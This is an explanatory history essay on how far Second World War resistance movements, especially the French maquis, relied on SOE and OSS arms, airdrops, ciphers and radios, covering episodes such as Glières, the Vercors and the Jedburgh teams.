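# How far wartime resistance movements depended on British and American arms, money and radios

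## What SOE and OSS were and how they supplied a resistance movement

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was the British secret service for sabotage and armed resistance during the Second World War. Its younger American counterpart, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), also gathered intelligence. Between 1940 and 1945 they sent agents, weapons, explosives, money and wireless sets to resistance movements in countries under German, Italian or Japanese occupation. By the end of 1942 the occupied territories in Europe included Poland, the Czech lands, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Yugoslavia, Greece and much of the western Soviet Union. In Asia, Japan held Burma, Malaya, the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and large parts of China. German troops took over northern and central Italy in September 1943, after the Italian government surrendered to the Allies.

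People resisted by printing illegal newspapers, going on strike, hiding shot-down airmen, reporting troop movements, cutting telephone lines and derailing trains. A smaller number lived in armed bands and fought. These activities needed very different amounts of help. A strike, for example, didn't require a parachute drop. So the will to resist, the number of people who acted on it, and the number who were able to fight depended on Britain and America to different degrees. Foreign weapons most directly affected the number able to fight.

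### Why Britain founded SOE

In late May 1940, with France collapsing, the British chiefs of staff had to explain how Britain might still win. They proposed economic pressure, bombing and widespread revolt in the conquered countries, and they asked for a special organisation to stir up the revolt. Britain already had a few small offices for such work. Section D, part of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), planned sabotage abroad. A War Office research branch called MI R studied guerrilla warfare, and a third office handled propaganda.

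Section D's experience in France had by then suggested that supplies alone were not enough. Before France fell, the section left ten small dumps of sabotage material across the north of the country, each with two Frenchmen in charge. It gave the twenty men neither adequate orders nor a base that could resupply them. They carried out no useful sabotage, and the survivors drifted into helping fugitives escape.

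Hugh Dalton, the Minister of Economic Warfare, wanted a new body independent of the War Office. His models were Sinn Féin in Ireland, the Chinese guerrillas fighting Japan, and the Spanish irregulars who had helped Wellington against Napoleon. Churchill gave him the task on 16 July 1940, and the War Cabinet approved SOE's charter on 22 July. Dalton wrote in his diary that Churchill told him to "set Europe ablaze". By the end of September the War Cabinet expected less of subversion, regarding it as a supplement to regular military operations and requiring it to fit the plan for them. SOE nonetheless grew to about 13,000 people.

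### How SOE and OSS divided the world

The United States began this work later than Britain. President Roosevelt made William Donovan his Coordinator of Information in July 1941. A presidential military order of 13 June 1942 established OSS under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. OSS had research, propaganda and counter-espionage branches that SOE did not have, but most of its field staff in Europe and Africa worked with local resistance groups on intelligence, sabotage or supply, according to the Strategic Services Unit's *War Report* (1949), the official account of OSS.

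On 26 June 1942 SOE and OSS agreed to divide the world into regions, each led by one of them. SOE kept the lead in Western Europe. According to ARSOF History, a publication on the history of American special operations, the Special Operations branch of OSS could work there under SOE's general supervision while remaining a separate body.

The agreement soon began to break down in Asia. It allowed OSS only a liaison presence in the India–Burma area, according to the website SOE in Burma (2019). But OSS had already raised a unit called Detachment 101 for service in China. When the unit could not get into China, it set up on a tea plantation at Nazira, in north-east India, and planned operations into Burma from there. In London, however, the two services had combined their special-operations headquarters by January 1944. The joint staff, called Special Force Headquarters, took charge of developing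 resistance in France and the Low Countries.

### The request: wireless operators and their ciphers

A delivery usually began with a message from a circuit, which was an SOE network built around an organiser, a courier and a wireless operator. The organiser chose a field and decided what the group needed. The wireless operator enciphered the request, sent it in Morse to a receiving station near London, and took down the reply. Most of the wireless traffic for F section, the part of SOE that worked in France independently of General de Gaulle, concerned the details of supply. By June 1944 SOE had more than 150 transmitters in France.

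The most common radio set there weighed thirty pounds and fitted into a suitcase about two feet long. It produced at most 20 watts, so its signal was weak, and it needed seventy feet of aerial, which a passing policeman might notice. Small removable crystals fixed the frequency, and each operator needed at least two, one for day and one for night.

In the early ciphers an operator memorised a phrase, often a line of poetry, and used it to shuffle the letters of the message. A short example gives the principle. Take the key RIVER and number its letters in alphabetical order, which gives 3-2-5-1-4. Write "SEND STENS TO FARM" underneath in rows of five:

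| R (3) | I (2) | V (5) | E (1) | R (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | E | N | D | S |
| T | E | N | S | T |
| O | F | A | R | M |

Reading down the columns in numbered order produces DSREE FSTOS TMNNA. Headquarters knows the phrase and can reverse the process. The method was weak because the operator had memorised the phrase and could reveal it if captured. There is no sign that the Germans broke SOE messages of this kind before a prisoner gave up the phrase, but once they had it, they could read every message enciphered with it.

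By the winter of 1943–44 SOE had a much better system, the one-time pad. The operator carried silk slips printed with random letters, and headquarters held the only copy. In the simplest version, the sender adds each letter of the message to the next letter on the slip, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. The letter S (18) plus a random K (10) makes 28, which wraps round to C (2). The operator burned each slip after using it. An eavesdropper can find a key that turns the cipher text into any message of the same length, so he cannot tell which message is real. A captured operator who had burned the used slips could not betray their keys, but operators complained that silk burned badly.

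If the Germans captured a radio operator, they could force him to keep transmitting or have one of their own men imitate him, and even a good cipher could not prove who was sending. SOE therefore gave each operator a security check, a deliberate peculiarity in his messages such as a wrong seventh letter. Its absence was meant to warn headquarters. When the Germans learned of this, SOE issued two checks, so that an operator could reveal the "bluff" check under pressure and keep the "true" one secret. In theory, a message with the bluff check but without the true one meant that the sender was a prisoner.

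In practice, poor reception and hurried coding filled genuine messages with accidental errors. A telegram of March 1944 warning London of arrests at Rouen arrived with both checks missing and many words misspelt. SOE also recorded each operator's rhythm of sending before departure, but a skilled enemy could copy that too, and German operators in the Netherlands did so with disastrous results.

Every transmission also gave away the operator's position. German direction-finding teams took bearings on the signal, and in a large town a long message would probably bring a detection van to the door within half an hour. To narrow the search, the Germans switched off the electricity one district at a time and noted when the signal stopped. Operators could post lookouts, run the set off a battery or move to the countryside. Their best protection was to send short messages at irregular times from different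 places.

In the early days radio operators sometimes spent several hours a day at their sets, and the Germans caught almost all of them. According to a neighbour who survived, Yolande Beekman of SOE's F section transmitted for months from the same place, at the same hour, on the same three days of the week. The Germans traced her set and later killed her at Dachau. In September 1943 one SOE security officer believed that direction-finding caused more casualties than infiltrators did. More flexible timetables reduced the danger, but they took a long time to introduce.

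### The flight and the reception committee

SOE did try delivering stores by sea. In December 1941 F section had waterproofed packages lowered off Brittany in lobster pots, and nobody collected them in time. For most of occupied Europe that left the air, and SOE had no air force. Until August 1941 the RAF never kept more than five aircraft in England for its work. The number reached 27 in November 1942 and at least 36 by the spring of 1944. At times SOE wanted as many as a hundred more sorties a month than the RAF could fly, nearly all of them to France. (A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.)

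Craven and Cate's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes the American procedure for handling supply requests. An agent in the field, or the London section responsible for that country, made the request. The heads of special operations in OSS and SOE decided its priority over other requests, and the Eighth Air Force approved the target. The commander of the supply squadrons then decided whether his crews could reach it that night. Meanwhile, the packing station filled the containers, which were long cylinders carried in the bomb racks. One type came apart into five cells, each light enough for one man to carry, and another held long weapons such as rifles.

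After the summer of 1941, the last message before a drop went out publicly on the BBC's foreign service, among strings of apparently meaningless sentences. The wireless operator Georges Bégué came up with the idea. "Aesculapius does not like mutton" told one group to expect a drop near Chaumont that night. The BBC added dummy sentences on quiet evenings so that the number of messages would not reveal how much was planned. Agents also used the broadcasts to prove to suspicious strangers that they spoke for London. An agent could invite a stranger to make up a sentence, which the BBC would read out a few nights later.

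When the reception committee, the local group that marked the ground and then collected and hid the supplies, heard its coded message, it went out to the field. Three people held torches in a line along the direction of the wind. The leader stood to one side and flashed an agreed Morse letter with a fourth torch, so that the lights formed a reversed L from above. Pilots navigated largely by map and moonlight, so most drops took place between the moon's first and last quarters. According to the Harrington Museum's *Operation Carpetbagger*, crews could also work on dark nights if the committee lit bonfires near a large river or lake. Once satisfied with the signal, the pilot came down to a few hundred feet, slowed almost to stalling speed and released the load.

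A French committee usually had 25 men for every 15 containers dropped, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The men had to carry off and hide the containers, their contents and the parachutes before daylight, when the Germans might come to look. They also had to get home after curfew, so some agents forged doctors' or gamekeepers' permits.

About two-fifths of the special-duty sorties to France failed. The success rate for night flights rose from about 45 per cent at first to 65 per cent in the first nine months of 1944. Bad weather caused between a quarter and a third of the failures, poor navigation about a tenth, and mechanical faults very few. In most of the other cases, the aircraft and the reception committee were not at the field at the same time. The supply system therefore depended on resisters too, since a sponsor could not arm a district where nobody was free to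 meet the aircraft at night and signal to it with a torch.

### What it took to arm 10,000 men

SOE's packers worked from standard loads. Load A filled 12 containers and held these firearms:

| Weapon | Number | Rounds packed for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bren light machine guns | 6 | 1,000 |
| Rifles | 36 | 150 |
| Sten sub-machine guns | 27 | 300 |
| Pistols | 5 | 50 |
| **Total firearms** | **74** | |

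If each aircraft carries one such load of 74 firearms, and each man gets one firearm, even if it is only a pistol, arming 10,000 men takes about 136 successful sorties (10,000 ÷ 74). A bigger aircraft did not necessarily deliver more guns, since the 15-container version of Load A added ammunition, explosives and bandages but no guns.

RF section, the part of SOE that worked in France with de Gaulle's staff, assumed that 10 per cent of a month's deliveries would soon be in enemy hands and another 10 per cent would disappear in transit. Resisters would use 20 per cent at once, which left 60 per cent for later operations. Delivering 10,000 firearms took about 136 successful sorties, so SOE would need about 225 (136 ÷ 0.6) to have that many still in store for a later rising. The percentages were guesswork, and RF section's own historian doubted that anyone would ever learn how accurate they were,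 but the order of magnitude is probably right. In the whole of 1942, only 93 successful sorties reached France.

At the 65 per cent success rate of 1944, 225 deliveries required about 350 flights. If each 12-container load took 20 people to carry, the reception committees would have put in some 4,500 person-nights of work.

A group with a gun for every man could still need more supplies. Counting the loose ammunition in Load A, each Sten came with about 540 rounds, enough for roughly a minute of continuous fire. Another standard SOE load, Load C, contained only ammunition, magazines and field dressings. Groups that fought needed repeated deliveries by air, while one delivery could be enough for a group that hid its guns and waited. Open guerrilla warfare therefore depended far more on a sponsor than occasional sabotage did.

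### Area H and the Carpetbaggers

The Americans brought supplies that the British were short of. In July 1943 Colonel Charles Vanderblue, who ran special operations for OSS in London, wrote that supplies were the greatest contribution his service could make. The following month Washington told his staff to prepare supplies for 100 agents, 35 Allied teams and 100,000 resistance fighters. The staff doubled their estimate of what those people would need because they expected heavy losses in delivery. The resulting list, which *ARSOF History* reproduces, included nearly 104,000 sub-machine guns, 24,000 carbines and almost 18 million rounds of ammunition.

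OSS packed these stores at Area H, a camp in the grounds of a country house at Holme, about eighty miles north of London and twenty miles from SOE's packing station. Builders finished it in about two months early in 1944, and it had room for 18 officers and 326 enlisted men. The packers stocked about 400 kinds of item. They had to know which weapons each resistance group already owned, since British and American guns took different ammunition. In July 1944 they needed to pack 10,000 containers a month, and they worked two shifts a day, seven days a week. They packed 50,162 containers in 1944.

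The aircraft came from American squadrons known as the Carpetbaggers, after the codename of their operation. They flew B-24 Liberator bombers, and many of their crews had hunted submarines. Mechanics painted the aircraft black and removed the belly turret, leaving a hole that agents could jump through. The crews trained with the RAF's special-duty squadrons and flew their first supply mission to France on the night of 4 January 1944.

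They began badly, completing only 28 of their 76 sorties in January and February, or 37 per cent. At that rate the 225 deliveries in the sum above would have taken about 610 take-offs. In March they completed 44 out of 72, and by the end of the war 1,860 out of 2,857, or 65 per cent, which was about the same as the British rate. A sortie counted as a success if the crew dropped the containers and came home. The crew could not tell whether the stores had survived the landing, or whether the men holding the torches were working for the Germans.

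### What a sponsor could provide

Arms were the bulkiest item a sponsor supplied, but it could also send explosives with reliable time fuses, of which British factories made over twelve million to Section D's design. It could send money for people who had gone into hiding and lost their wages, and radios so that groups could ask for help and receive orders. Its schools in Scotland and southern England taught agents to shoot, demolish a railway line and live under a false name, and the agents passed some of this on. The sponsor also coordinated groups by radio and through the BBC, whose broadcasts on the evening of 5 June 1944 called French sabotage groups into action hours before the Allies landed in Normandy.

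Britain and the United States also offered the prospect of an invading army. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, used this point in July 1943 to argue against diverting more bombers to the resistance in Western Europe. He wrote that a rising there could succeed only once, and only when German power in the West was close to breaking, which the Allies could not begin to bring about for another nine to twelve months. Until then, he thought the aircraft would do more good bombing Germany. He was willing to lend some to the Balkans, where guerrillas were already fighting and could produce immediate results.

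## France: airdrops and the growth of the armed maquis, 1943–1944

Almost all of the weapons sent to France arrived in 1944. SOE's staff compiled the figures below just after the war. They include flights from both Britain and the Mediterranean, but only successful ones.

| Period | Successful sorties | Tons of stores |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1941 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 1942 | 93 | 23 |
| January–March 1943 | 22 | 20 |
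| April–June 1943 | 167 | 149 |
| July–September 1943 | 329 | 278 |
| October–December 1943 | 107 | 139 |
| January–March 1944 | 759 | 938 |
| April–June 1944 | 1,969 | 2,689 |
| July–September 1944 | 4,030 | 6,248 |
| **Total** | **7,498** | **10,485.5** |

Less than 6 per cent of the total arrived before 1944. About three-fifths arrived after June 1944, when the Allied armies were already ashore in Normandy. Other surviving figures differ from these. Wieviorka's *The French Resistance* (2016) gives more than 3,800 tons for January to late May 1944, which is more than the table shows for the entire first half of the year. On either count, the great majority came in the last nine months.

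Deliveries halved at the end of 1943, partly because of three stormy months in a row. SOE also had only 23 Halifax bombers for the whole of northern and north-western Europe, and in November the British chiefs of staff ranked France third among SOE's priorities, behind the Balkans and German-occupied Italy. The Allies didn't want a guerrilla war in France before they were ready to invade, so in 1943 they preferred to send explosives for saboteurs. According to Wieviorka, de Gaulle's networks received more than 13,000 pounds of explosives in September 1943, and SOE's own groups received about 6,000.

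### Where the recruits came from

The maquis were bands of men, called maquisards, who lived in the French countryside and had weapons or hoped to get them. The first bands formed at the end of 1942, when Germany was demanding French workers for its factories. Vichy, the French government that collaborated with the occupiers, had passed a law in September 1942 allowing it to conscript men for labour. On 16 February 1943 it replaced this law with a Compulsory Labour Service, known by its French initials, STO.

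Wieviorka estimates that between 200,000 and 350,000 people went into hiding to escape the STO. Perhaps a quarter of them joined the resistance in some form, and the others hid on farms, at home or with relatives. The share who went to live in the maquis was smaller still. *The maquis*, on the French defence ministry's history site Chemins de mémoire, puts it at 10 per cent or more. The historian Stéphane Simonnet puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Joël Drogland's review of his 2015 book (*A LIRE : Maquis et maquisards La Résistance en armes 1942-1944*, Theatrum Belli). Applied to Wieviorka's totals, those shares give between 20,000 and 70,000 men, roughly the range of estimates of the maquis's size before the invasion.

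Men joined the maquis before the Allies had dropped many weapons. There were about 25,000 maquisards in the summer of 1943, but by the end of June aircraft had delivered less than 200 tons of supplies to the entire French resistance since the start of the war. By the beginning of 1944 there were about 41,000, even though deliveries had just halved. This continued growth suggests that airdrops were not driving recruitment.

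In March 1943, after several dozen evaders had taken refuge in the Alpine department of Haute-Savoie, the heads of the southern resistance movements repeatedly telegraphed London for help. The British refused to arm the maquis. They calculated that supplying 40,000 or 50,000 men indefinitely would take far too many aircraft from other work, and they feared that disorder in France would lead Germany to send more divisions there before the invasion. The RAF had also lost three of the six Halifaxes it sent on an early attempt to drop supplies near Annemasse, at a time when it had only about fifteen aircraft for such missions.

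The evaders therefore depended on other French people. Town clerks could make false identity papers, doctors could sign false certificates, and farmers could take a man in and give him work. Michel Brault, a lawyer in the resistance movement Combat, ran a clandestine relief service that tried to supply the larger bands with food, clothing and medical stores so that they wouldn't rob their neighbours. London helped pay for some of this. Protest needed no foreign supply. On 10 March 1943, when a train was due to take 300 conscripts from Romans, in the Drôme, the town went on strike, two or three thousand people invaded the railway yard, and women lay down on the tracks. Vichy's police cleared them away, and the train left five hours late.

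Conscription gave the resistance a large pool of possible recruits, but most of them wanted to avoid deportation and had no plans to fight. Wieviorka notes that 418,000 people, more than half of those eligible for the STO, obtained legal exemptions. By the eve of the invasion, nearly a million were working for Germany in protected French firms, and many who refused to go to Germany were willing to work for it at home.

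Weapons may also have attracted recruits. A British intelligence memorandum of February 1944 attributed to Colonel Passy, the head of de Gaulle's secret service, the prediction that bands of under a thousand might grow to over ten thousand if they had arms and an opportunity. Passy later pointed out that he had been in Algiers all that month. The prediction is hard to test because the arms and the opportunity came at the same time. Volunteers rushed to join after the Normandy landings, just as the drops were reaching their peak, and many would probably have come forward even if there had been no weapons for them.

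### How many had weapons

Estimates of the number armed vary by a factor of twelve.

| Date | Men in the maquis | People with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1943 | about 25,000 | no good estimate |
| November 1943 | 30,000 in the southern zone | 4,000–5,000 of these |
| Early 1944 | about 41,000 | no good estimate |
| Spring 1944 | 50,000–100,000 | in the whole resistance, from 10,000 to 125,000 |

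The figures for November 1943 come from Emmanuel d'Astier, the commissioner for the interior in de Gaulle's committee in Algiers. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, he told a press conference on 15 November that only 4,000 to 5,000 of the 30,000 maquisards in the former Free Zone, about one in seven, had weapons. (The Free Zone was the southern part of France, which Germany had left unoccupied until November 1942.) D'Astier was about to ask the British for more arms, so he had reason to present the maquis as large and badly equipped. That autumn the SOE officer Forest Yeo-Thomas reported that Brault was in touch with only 12,000 maquisards in the south and 6,000 in the north.

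Chemins de mémoire puts the maquis at barely more than 50,000 in the spring of 1944 and describes them as poorly armed. British planners thought there might be 100,000. SOE gave the highest estimate of armed strength, calculating that by mid-May F section had armed about 75,000 people and RF section about 50,000, or 125,000 in all.

A surviving list of the weapons dropped, mostly between February and mid-May, suggests where this estimate came from:

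| Weapon | Number dropped |
|---|---:|
| Sten sub-machine guns | 76,290 |
| Pistols | 27,961 |
| Rifles | 16,945 |
| Bren light machine guns | 3,441 |
| **Total** | **124,637** |

The total is almost exactly 125,000, and the division between the two sections also matches. SOE seems to have counted one armed person for every gun, so someone with a pistol counted the same as someone with a Bren. Only about one gun in six was a rifle or a Bren, the weapons useful at a distance. The Sten was easy to hide, but it was inaccurate and tended to jam, and a beginner could empty a magazine without hitting anything.

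The estimate also leaves out the guns that the Germans captured when they broke up SOE's networks in 1943. Those losses may have cut the number of armed people by about a third, to some 83,000. That reduction is a guess, and it looks high, because everything flown in before 1944 was probably only about a quarter of what had arrived by mid-May. To take a third, the Germans would have had to capture all of it and some of the 1944 deliveries too. Losses were certainly heavy in some places. Near Bordeaux, André Grandclément, a resistance leader whom the Gestapo had persuaded to change sides, led the Germans to a third of one network's weapons.

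Ammunition was a tighter limit. Brault thought that hardly 10,000 maquisards had enough for more than one day's fighting at the end of April. A British estimate for the end of May gave the same figure for the whole resistance, and counted 40,000 people armed in some degree. Another 60,000 unarmed people belonged to groups in touch with London, and 350,000 more to groups not directly in touch. Including everyone who might help passively raised the estimate to about three million. For every person who could fight for more than a day, there were about 45 in organised groups and 300 who might help in some way. Even if these rough numbers are moderately wrong, France had many more willing people than usable weapons in the spring of 1944.

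### Churchill's meeting of 27 January 1944

De Gaulle's committee and SOE both asked for more aircraft in January 1944, and the chiefs of staff considered the requests on the 19th. Portal, for the RAF, was still unwilling to weaken the bombing of Germany. He offered about sixty sorties a month by Stirling aircraft from a transport group.

Personal appeals to Churchill were more successful. D'Astier saw him in Marrakesh on 14 January, and Yeo-Thomas got an interview through a family friend of the Churchills. Brault, who had come to England that month, had visited dozens of maquis, while Yeo-Thomas had seen three or four and d'Astier had never lived in one. Brault could explain in practical detail what the bands needed. SOE's senior officers took him to their minister, Lord Selborne, who took him to Churchill.

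On 27 January Churchill called a meeting of ministers, officers and officials, with d'Astier present. D'Astier assured him that French groups would not turn the weapons on each other, which mattered because the British were already dealing with rival resistance armies in Yugoslavia. He also said the maquis were killing two Germans for every man they lost, a claim nobody could check. Churchill imagined a large guerrilla stronghold east of the Rhône, a second Yugoslavia according to Weapons and Warfare, and decided on more drops.

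The decision was more modest, and Bomber Command's main effort remained the bombing of Germany. Drops to the maquis would come first among its secondary operations, followed by other SOE flights, attacks on the launching sites for Germany's secret weapons, and laying mines at sea. None of this was to interfere with flights for the intelligence services.

Successful sorties to France rose from 107 in the last quarter of 1943 to 759 in the first quarter of 1944, even though bad weather prevented most flights in February. Churchill was only partly responsible for the increase. The American Carpetbaggers had begun flying to France more than three weeks before the meeting, and more aircraft were already on the way. The Allies had also agreed at Tehran to invade in the spring, which removed the main reason for keeping the maquis short of arms. Churchill's ruling gave France a better claim on the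 additional aircraft, and his enthusiasm helped SOE resist rival services that wanted its flights cut.

Churchill soon complained that some of the drops were reaching the wrong people. Selborne, who had an interest in defending his own service, replied that losses on the dropping grounds were under 5 per cent. The usual planning allowance, which Wieviorka also gives, was 20 per cent.

### Glières

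At the end of January the resistance began sending men up to the Glières plateau in Haute-Savoie. Vichy had just imposed a state of siege on the department, and the men needed somewhere to hide. London also saw the plateau as a good place to drop arms for the whole Alpine resistance. Wieviorka points out that these aims were incompatible, because dozens of parachutes would draw attention to the men hiding there.

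Between 400 and 500 men had arrived by March. Their commander was Théodose Morel, a regular officer who had fought the Italians in 1940. For about three weeks, Morel's men and the Vichy police surrounding them left each other alone. The drops then began with 54 containers on 14 February, followed by more on 5 March and about 100 tons on the night of 10 March. That last delivery was roughly a tenth of everything France received in the quarter.

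On 3 and 6 February Maurice Schumann, de Gaulle's spokesman on the BBC, had called on anyone with a weapon to join the maquis of Haute-Savoie. He advised caution on 9 March, but the truce broke down that night. After the police arrested a medical student from the maquis, Morel led an attack on their quarters in the village of Entremont. He took their captain prisoner, but the captain pulled out a hidden pistol and killed him.

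Vichy then sent in the Milice, its paramilitary force, and the Germans sent the 157th Reserve Division under General Pflaum. After a skirmish on 26 March, Morel's successor, Captain Maurice Anjot, saw that the plateau was indefensible. He ordered his men to disperse that evening, and many walked through the snow into the cordon. The maquis lost 210 men and the Germans at most four. The historian Claude Barbier, whom Wieviorka quotes, calculates that nearly half of the men who had been on the plateau were killed, deported, imprisoned or sent to work camps.

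The Germans found at least four firearms for every one of Anjot's men who had been there: 722 rifles, 1,011 automatic pistols, 122 automatic rifles and 160 revolvers. They found only one heavy machine gun. The men had stayed to receive weapons for the rest of the region but had no time to move them down to the valley. Wieviorka quotes another writer's judgement that the first drop trapped them by "turning them into guards of a stock of weapons they could not use".

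Supply didn't necessarily improve a band's chances of survival. D'Astier had told Churchill that the maquis were in acute danger without arms, but at Glières the delivery made the danger worse. A very large delivery could force men to stay in a place they should have left. Many small bands in central and southern France never had any contact with London and aimed only to keep their members from being sent to work in Germany. They survived as long as nobody talked about them.

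A year earlier, Henri Frenay, the founder of Combat, had proposed a safer approach in which fighting groups of no more than about thirty men, supplied from mountain bases, would strike quickly and refuse pitched battles. The fighting in Corsica in September and October 1943 supported his view. A French battalion trained by SOE did well there by splitting into groups of three or four, while local partisans who gathered in larger groups were easier targets for the Germans.

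The BBC turned Glières into a legend in which 500 Frenchmen held off 12,000 Germans. *Resistance on the Eve of D-Day* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of France at war, argues that the defeat at Glières should have been a warning, but that too many people were too committed to the idea of the maquis to change their expectations.

### The daylight drops and the Vercors

Daylight drops offered a way to deliver much more at once. The Air Ministry rejected the idea in February 1944 because it expected heavy losses while German fighters were still strong over France. American aircraft made a small drop in the Alps on 10 March, and after the Normandy landings they returned in force:

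| Date | Containers dropped |
|---|---:|
| 25 June 1944 | 2,077 |
| 14 July 1944 | 3,780 |
| 1 August 1944 | 2,281 |
| 9 September 1944 | 810 |

On 14 July 1944 American aircraft dropped about 70 per cent as many containers in France as Britain-based aircraft had dropped there in all of 1943. The operation, codenamed Cadillac, supplied maquis in several parts of central and south-eastern France. The best-known dropping ground was near Vassieux on the Vercors, a plateau south-west of Grenoble about thirty miles long and twelve wide, with cliffs around much of it. According to Chemins de mémoire's *14 July 1944*, 72 B-17 bombers dropped 862 containers there, holding 94 tonnes of arms, ammunition and explosives. Almost as soon as the bombers had gone, German aircraft attacked the field, and they continued until dusk. The maquisards had to take cover in the woods and spend the following nights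 collecting what was left.

A joint British, American and French mission that arrived in January found about 3,000 maquisards on the Vercors, of whom 500 had light weapons. Some of the men knew how to use heavy weapons, and the mission asked for Vickers machine guns, mortars and anti-tank weapons. It wanted no more Stens, because the Vercors already had enough. In April Francis Cammaerts, one of F section's best organisers, also reported that supplies were plentiful but of the wrong kind, and that the plateau needed long-range and anti-tank weapons.

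French regular officers in Algiers and London hoped that large maquis would seize areas like the Vercors and hold them as landing grounds for Allied troops. The Allies had rejected this plan in February, but French leaders went ahead with it there. On 21 July, a week after the large airdrop, Pflaum attacked about 4,000 maquisards with some 8,000 to 10,000 men. By 5 August the Germans had killed 639 maquisards and lost 65 dead.

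Mortars and anti-tank guns might have increased the attackers' losses, but the maquis would probably have needed Allied troops as well to hold the plateau for long. According to *Resistance on the Eve of D-Day*, Allied planners overestimated both the natural strength of the mountain strongholds and the readiness of the British and Americans to reinforce them. After the war, French communists in particular accused the Allies and the Gaullists of having betrayed the maquis. The complaint has some merit, since the men on the plateau expected help that the Allies had never agreed to give. But it also let people avoid asking whether lightly armed men should have been defending a plateau at all.

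Sponsors also send arms where their own plans require them. According to Wieviorka, Brittany, which was close to the front, received 29,029 weapons in the summer of 1944, while the region covering the Ardennes, Alsace and Moselle received 2,025. Nothing suggests that this difference reflected how willing people in each region were to fight.

### What the resistance did with little weight

Above all, Allied commanders wanted the resistance to delay German reinforcements heading for Normandy, and much of this work required few guns. French and British planners had prepared lists of railway lines to cut, and on 5 June the BBC broadcast 210 coded messages to set the plans in motion. Wieviorka reports that the resistance made some 950 of 1,050 planned cuts in June. Saboteurs sometimes used explosives, but more often they unbolted a rail and pushed it out of line, so that the next train derailed.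 Telephone workers helped disable most of the main cables.

Industrial sabotage also required few supplies. The explosives used in all the main confirmed attacks on French factories and other industrial targets weighed about 3,000 pounds in total, less than a ton and a half out of more than 10,000 tons of stores. These operations needed someone who worked on the line or in the factory, a little training and an order to act at the right time. The order usually came from London. A band that wanted to ambush a column or hold a road needed a far greater weight of guns and ammunition, and the drops of 1944 made an enormous difference to this kind of fighting.

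Historians still disagree about how much the sabotage slowed the Germans. One infantry division took seventeen days to travel from Redon to Avranches, averaging about seven miles a day. But two of the most important armoured divisions, the 12th SS and Panzer Lehr, lost only 24 hours, according to Wieviorka. Allied aircraft also delayed the Germans by forcing convoys to travel by night, and nobody can fully separate this effect from that of the sabotage.

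### "No military value"

In July 1945 Eisenhower's headquarters (SHAEF) concluded that without the organisation, communications, material, training and leadership that SOE had supplied, resistance "would have been of no military value". Two of Eisenhower's senior staff officers, Frederick Morgan and Walter Bedell Smith, sent this assessment to the British and American chiefs of staff.

SHAEF's 1945 verdict praised its own organisation when it praised SOE, because the joint SOE and OSS headquarters had become part of SHAEF in the spring of 1944. Morgan had advised in 1943 that the invasion plan should treat help from the resistance as a bonus, and the verdict let him acknowledge that help without giving the French much independent credit. A good report was also useful to SOE's friends, because the government was preparing to close the service. None of this makes the verdict false, but SHAEF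 had given the resistance less credit during the campaign. According to Wieviorka, its view in the summer of 1944 was that air attack had caused most of the delay to German troops and that the resistance had played only a secondary part.

The verdict is close to the truth for the armed bands. They had some hidden French army weapons and whatever they could capture, but only London could send enough to arm tens of thousands of men. According to Theatrum Belli, Simonnet reaches the same conclusion about the supply of arms, though he considers the maquis's military effectiveness debatable even with those arms. Wieviorka goes further, arguing that the internal resistance could not have grown as it did without outside subsidies.

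Even without SOE, the French resistance as a whole would have had some military value. In a 1945 report to Roosevelt, William Donovan, the head of OSS, estimated that de Gaulle's secret service had provided 80 per cent of the intelligence on which the Normandy invasion relied. He had reason to rate this intelligence highly, because OSS had handled some of it. French people gathered it by counting trains and drawing coastal defences, for which they had no use for parachuted Sten guns, but agents needed British radios and aircraft to get much of it out. A railwayman with a spanner could also have derailed a train without SOE, but he would not have known which night to do it.

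SHAEF's list of what SOE supplied also leaves out the local help that SOE could not supply. Its agents depended every day on farmers to hide them, drivers to move their containers and neighbours to keep quiet. So did the SAS parties, uniformed British raiders who joined them in 1944. Both groups found their work much harder in the German-speaking part of Alsace, where fewer people supported the Allies. They had little to gain by crediting the local population, so their experience deserves some weight.

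Alsace, which received very few weapons, is also an imperfect comparison because Germany had annexed the province and policed it more harshly than the rest of France. Public support elsewhere also changed over time. By July and August 1944, after four years of shortages and arrests and a long run of German defeats, most French people were openly friendly to the Allies, whereas in 1943 an agent had found many more who were frightened or simply trying to get by. SOE's largest deliveries therefore arrived when its agents could most easily find people to receive them, and some of what those weapons seemed to achieve was due to the change in public mood.

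## France: Jedburgh teams and American Operational Groups

After the Normandy landings, the Allies sent uniformed soldiers to join the groups they had been arming. Besides the SAS, they sent Jedburgh teams and Operational Groups. A Jedburgh team was two officers and a radio operator, who put local resisters in touch with London, got weapons for them and advised their leaders. An Operational Group was a larger American unit that OSS had trained to fight behind German lines and to help others do so.

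### Recruits, training and numbers

SOE developed the Jedburgh idea in 1942, according to Lewis's US Army study of eleven teams in northern France, *Jedburgh Team Operations in Support of the 12th Army Group, August 1944* (1991). In the first proposal, each team would bring arms for about forty men and then arrange further drops by radio. SOE tested the idea in a March 1943 exercise, with a battalion of the Royal Welsh Fusiliers playing the resistance, and concluded that teams should land at least forty miles behind the enemy's front. Planners reckoned that a team would need three days to get to work, so an army couldn't count on it in a fast-moving battle.

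Each team had to include at least one member from the country where it would work. *The Moon Is Down* (Jones, 1999) cites a December 1943 directive for the teams to train and supply resistance groups and lead them on operations, but not to take command of the resistance. Its drafters expected the sight of Allied uniforms to raise morale and give local people a rallying point.

OSS looked for officers who spoke French, had some military training and could lead. It chose 55 for training in Britain, and only 35 of them became Jedburghs. The last seventy French volunteers did not reach the training school at Milton Hall, a country house near Peterborough, until March 1944, after a recruiting drive in the Middle East. The trainees practised demolition, ambushes, night navigation, Morse and the use of German weapons. They chose their own team-mates. The U.S. Army Special Operations Command counts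 103 French, 90 British, 83 American, 5 Belgian and 5 Dutch trainees.

The Operational Groups recruited from the US Army's infantry and engineers, and only about a tenth of the men whom OSS interviewed volunteered. *Office of the Strategic Services* (Shaver, 1993), a US Army thesis on the groups sent from England, gives the standard strength from June 1944 as two officers and 15 men. Many of the men in England were Norwegian speakers from a ski battalion. They trained in the Scottish mountains and learned to attack bridges, railways and supply dumps, and to stop the retreating Germans from destroying such sites.

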